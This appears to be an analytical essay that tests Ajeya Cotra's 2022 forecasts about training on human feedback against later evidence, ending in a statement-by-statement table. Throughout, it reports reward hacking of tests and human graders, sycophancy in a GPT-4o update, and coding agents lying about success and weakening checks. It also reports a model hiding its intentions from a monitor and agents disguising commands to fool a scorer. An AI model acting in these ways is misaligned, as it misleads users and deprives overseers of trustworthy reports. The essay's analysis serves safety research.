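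People who follow current models closely still disagree about whether the models play the training game. In the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, one participant said they don't, if the phrase means actively modeling the training process and doing what earns high reward even in very unfamiliar environments. Another was less sure, and thought that Anthropic's models probably don't do this with even moderate competence, but that some of OpenAI's, possibly older ones, do.

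### Human graders

After 2022, models exploited human graders as well as automated checks. Wen and colleagues (2024) used human feedback to train language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. The training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 points for the programs.

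Ngo, Chan and Mindermann cite the study in their 2025 revision as evidence of reward hacking that exploits knowledge of human fallibility. The study shows that the models became more persuasive, but not that they intended to deceive anyone, since training would have reinforced convincing wrong answers either way. The distinction between human and automated graders is also less clear in the programming half, where some incorrect programs passed all the tests that the human judges had written to check them. The judges trusted tests that missed the error, and a company's automated test suite fails in the same way.

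A larger example followed in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. The company began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It thought this had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version.

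*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critical opinion piece, attributes the flattery simply to training on these ratings. OpenAI instead blames several changes that each looked helpful but together did harm. On both accounts, people rewarded the model for pleasing them, which fits Cotra's comparison with customers who tip a friendly barista. The GPT-4o update isn't evidence that the model understood its training, because raters who like flattery will reinforce it whether or not the model knows why.

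Reward hacking of automated checks may have drawn more notice than flattery partly because it is easier to recognize. A researcher can compare a program's verdict with the code it accepted, and can often point to the exact place where a model got around a test. Flattery is spread over thousands of conversations in which no single answer is clearly a cheat. The record can't show which of the two behaviors is more common.

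### What basic safety training removed

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Magma's researchers correct Alex's bad behavior by changing its training, then test it with new opportunities to misbehave. Cotra expected this to work on everything people could understand and test for. Eventually, she wrote, none of the safety tests Magma could set up would show Alex behaving deceitfully or harmfully. She feared the company would then trust a model that had only learned to pass the tests.

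So far, companies have not reached that point. Models cheat in tests that their developers and outside evaluators run, sometimes against explicit instructions. They also misbehave in ordinary use. Transluce, a research organization, examined real coding sessions in 2026 to see how often models lied about whether a task had succeeded or weakened the checks on their work. Rogero reports high rates of both, with nearly 2% of sessions containing a flagrant or highly consequential case. This is some evidence that habits that earn reward in training carry over to work for users.

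Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar problems with sloppy work and exaggerated claims of success. The author concedes that he often gives models tasks that are very difficult or hard to check, which makes such behavior more common and more visible. Similarly, in Thaman's benchmark, models that didn't cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. A developer who tests a model mainly on easy tasks could conclude too early that safety training has worked.

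Cotra listed encouraging self-harm and addictive behavior among the problems that basic safety training would fix. The opinion piece on OpenAI argues that GPT-4o appears to have been a major driver of chatbot-encouraged suicides, even after the company withdrew the April update. In a 2026 interview quoted in the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

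Anthropic's experiment from November 2025 supports part of Cotra's prediction. After the model had learned to cheat, the researchers gave it ordinary safety training with human feedback on conversations. As Cotra expected, the model then behaved well in tests that resembled those conversations. It remained misaligned on more complex tasks, which the researchers could see because they tested those too.

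Her prediction concerned a model much more capable than those of 2025, and she said only that the misbehavior would disappear eventually. By her argument, visible cheating is also less worrying than cheating that nobody can detect. Still, the persistence of visible cheating should not count as a success for the forecast, because she expected the usual methods to solve these everyday problems well enough for companies to sell the models with confidence, and companies sold the models without solving those problems.

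### Software and other checkable work

Cotra expected decisive evidence to work well in math and physics but didn't say whether it would also work well in software. Judging by later training results, much of software belongs with the softer subjects. DeepSeek could rely on exact answers in math, but models OpenAI and Anthropic trained on code repeatedly found ways to pass checks without doing the work.

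Rogero finds general agreement that making tests harder to exploit reduces cheating. But a stronger model may find gaps that a weaker one missed. In June 2026 the Qwen team argued, in a paper subtitled *No Silver Bullet for Coding Agent Rewards*, that reward hacking becomes more common as coding models become too capable for automatic checkers to judge their work. Cotra made nearly the same argument about human evaluators when she imagined Magma hiring ever wiser people to grade Alex.

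### How later writers describe the forecasts

The forecasts don't seem to have been known for covering only human raters, since two later reviews don't mention such a limit. In LessWrong's annual review of posts from 2022, a reviewer calls Cotra's essay a clear statement of one of the main arguments for catastrophic risk and doesn't mention graders. A review of the paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann discusses only how well it introduces the subject to machine-learning researchers.

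Cotra's wording comes closest to the narrow description. In July 2022 a LessWrong reader remarked that the failure in her essay seemed very similar to problems with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Cotra replied that many safety researchers agreed with the essay that "pure human feedback is likely to lead to takeover". By "pure" she probably meant human judgment without help from models, because later in the reply she contrasted pure human feedback with models that write critiques to help human judges. Read on its own, the word seems to rule out automated rewards.

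The name of Cotra's scenario, HFDT, may also have encouraged the narrow reading. A later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum says HFDT "basically is what it sounds like", although Cotra had cautioned that the name isn't quite accurate. The essay then quotes her definition, including the "other metrics of performance", so a careful reader would still learn that human feedback was only part of the training signal.

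Cotra's post about the Hugging Face attack doesn't refer to her 2022 scenario. Rogero doesn't discuss the forecasts either, but lists user ratings, benchmark scores and unit tests together as imperfect measures that models learn to exploit. None of these writers claims the forecasts were only about human raters.

### Statement by statement

| Statement in the texts | Later evidence | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
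| Developers will combine human feedback with automated rewards (Cotra) | DeepSeek used programs and preference models for R1; OpenAI used a reward model for personality and tests for code | Correct |
| Human feedback will be "especially important" (Cotra) | R1-Zero improved greatly in math without it; R1 needed it for general requests | Too strong for reasoning, reasonable for conversation |
| Human feedback is an improvement on fully automated rewards (Cotra, Ngo) | DeepSeek trusted exact checks more than learned graders; models exploited both test suites and human raters | Doubtful as a general rule, and wrong for DeepSeek's math tasks |
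| Rewards will depend more on results as people lose track of the work (Cotra) | DeepSeek rewarded results from the start because they were easy to check | Right about the direction, but for a different reason |
| Decisive evidence will work well in math and physics (Cotra) | Exact answers worked for R1's math; models often gamed tests of code | Holds for math so far, but does not extend to most software |
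| Evaluators will reward charm and convincing falsehoods (Cotra) | Wen and colleagues' experiment; the GPT-4o update | Correct, though neither case shows deliberate deception |
| Penalties teach models which misbehavior goes unnoticed (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann) | OpenAI's model hid its intentions when a monitor penalized them | Supported, with an automatic monitor |
| What a model learns from exploiting graders will carry over to new situations (Cotra) | Anthropic's model went from cheating on code to sabotage | Supported in an experiment, possibly through another mechanism |
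| Tampering with logs is more speculative than mild manipulation (Cotra) | Agents disguised commands in their records to fool an automated scorer | Tampering happened, and its target was a program |
| Basic safety training will eventually remove all misbehavior that people can test for (Cotra) | Models cheated against instructions and misled users; Anthropic's model behaved well only in conversations | Wrong so far for coding agents, still open for more capable models |
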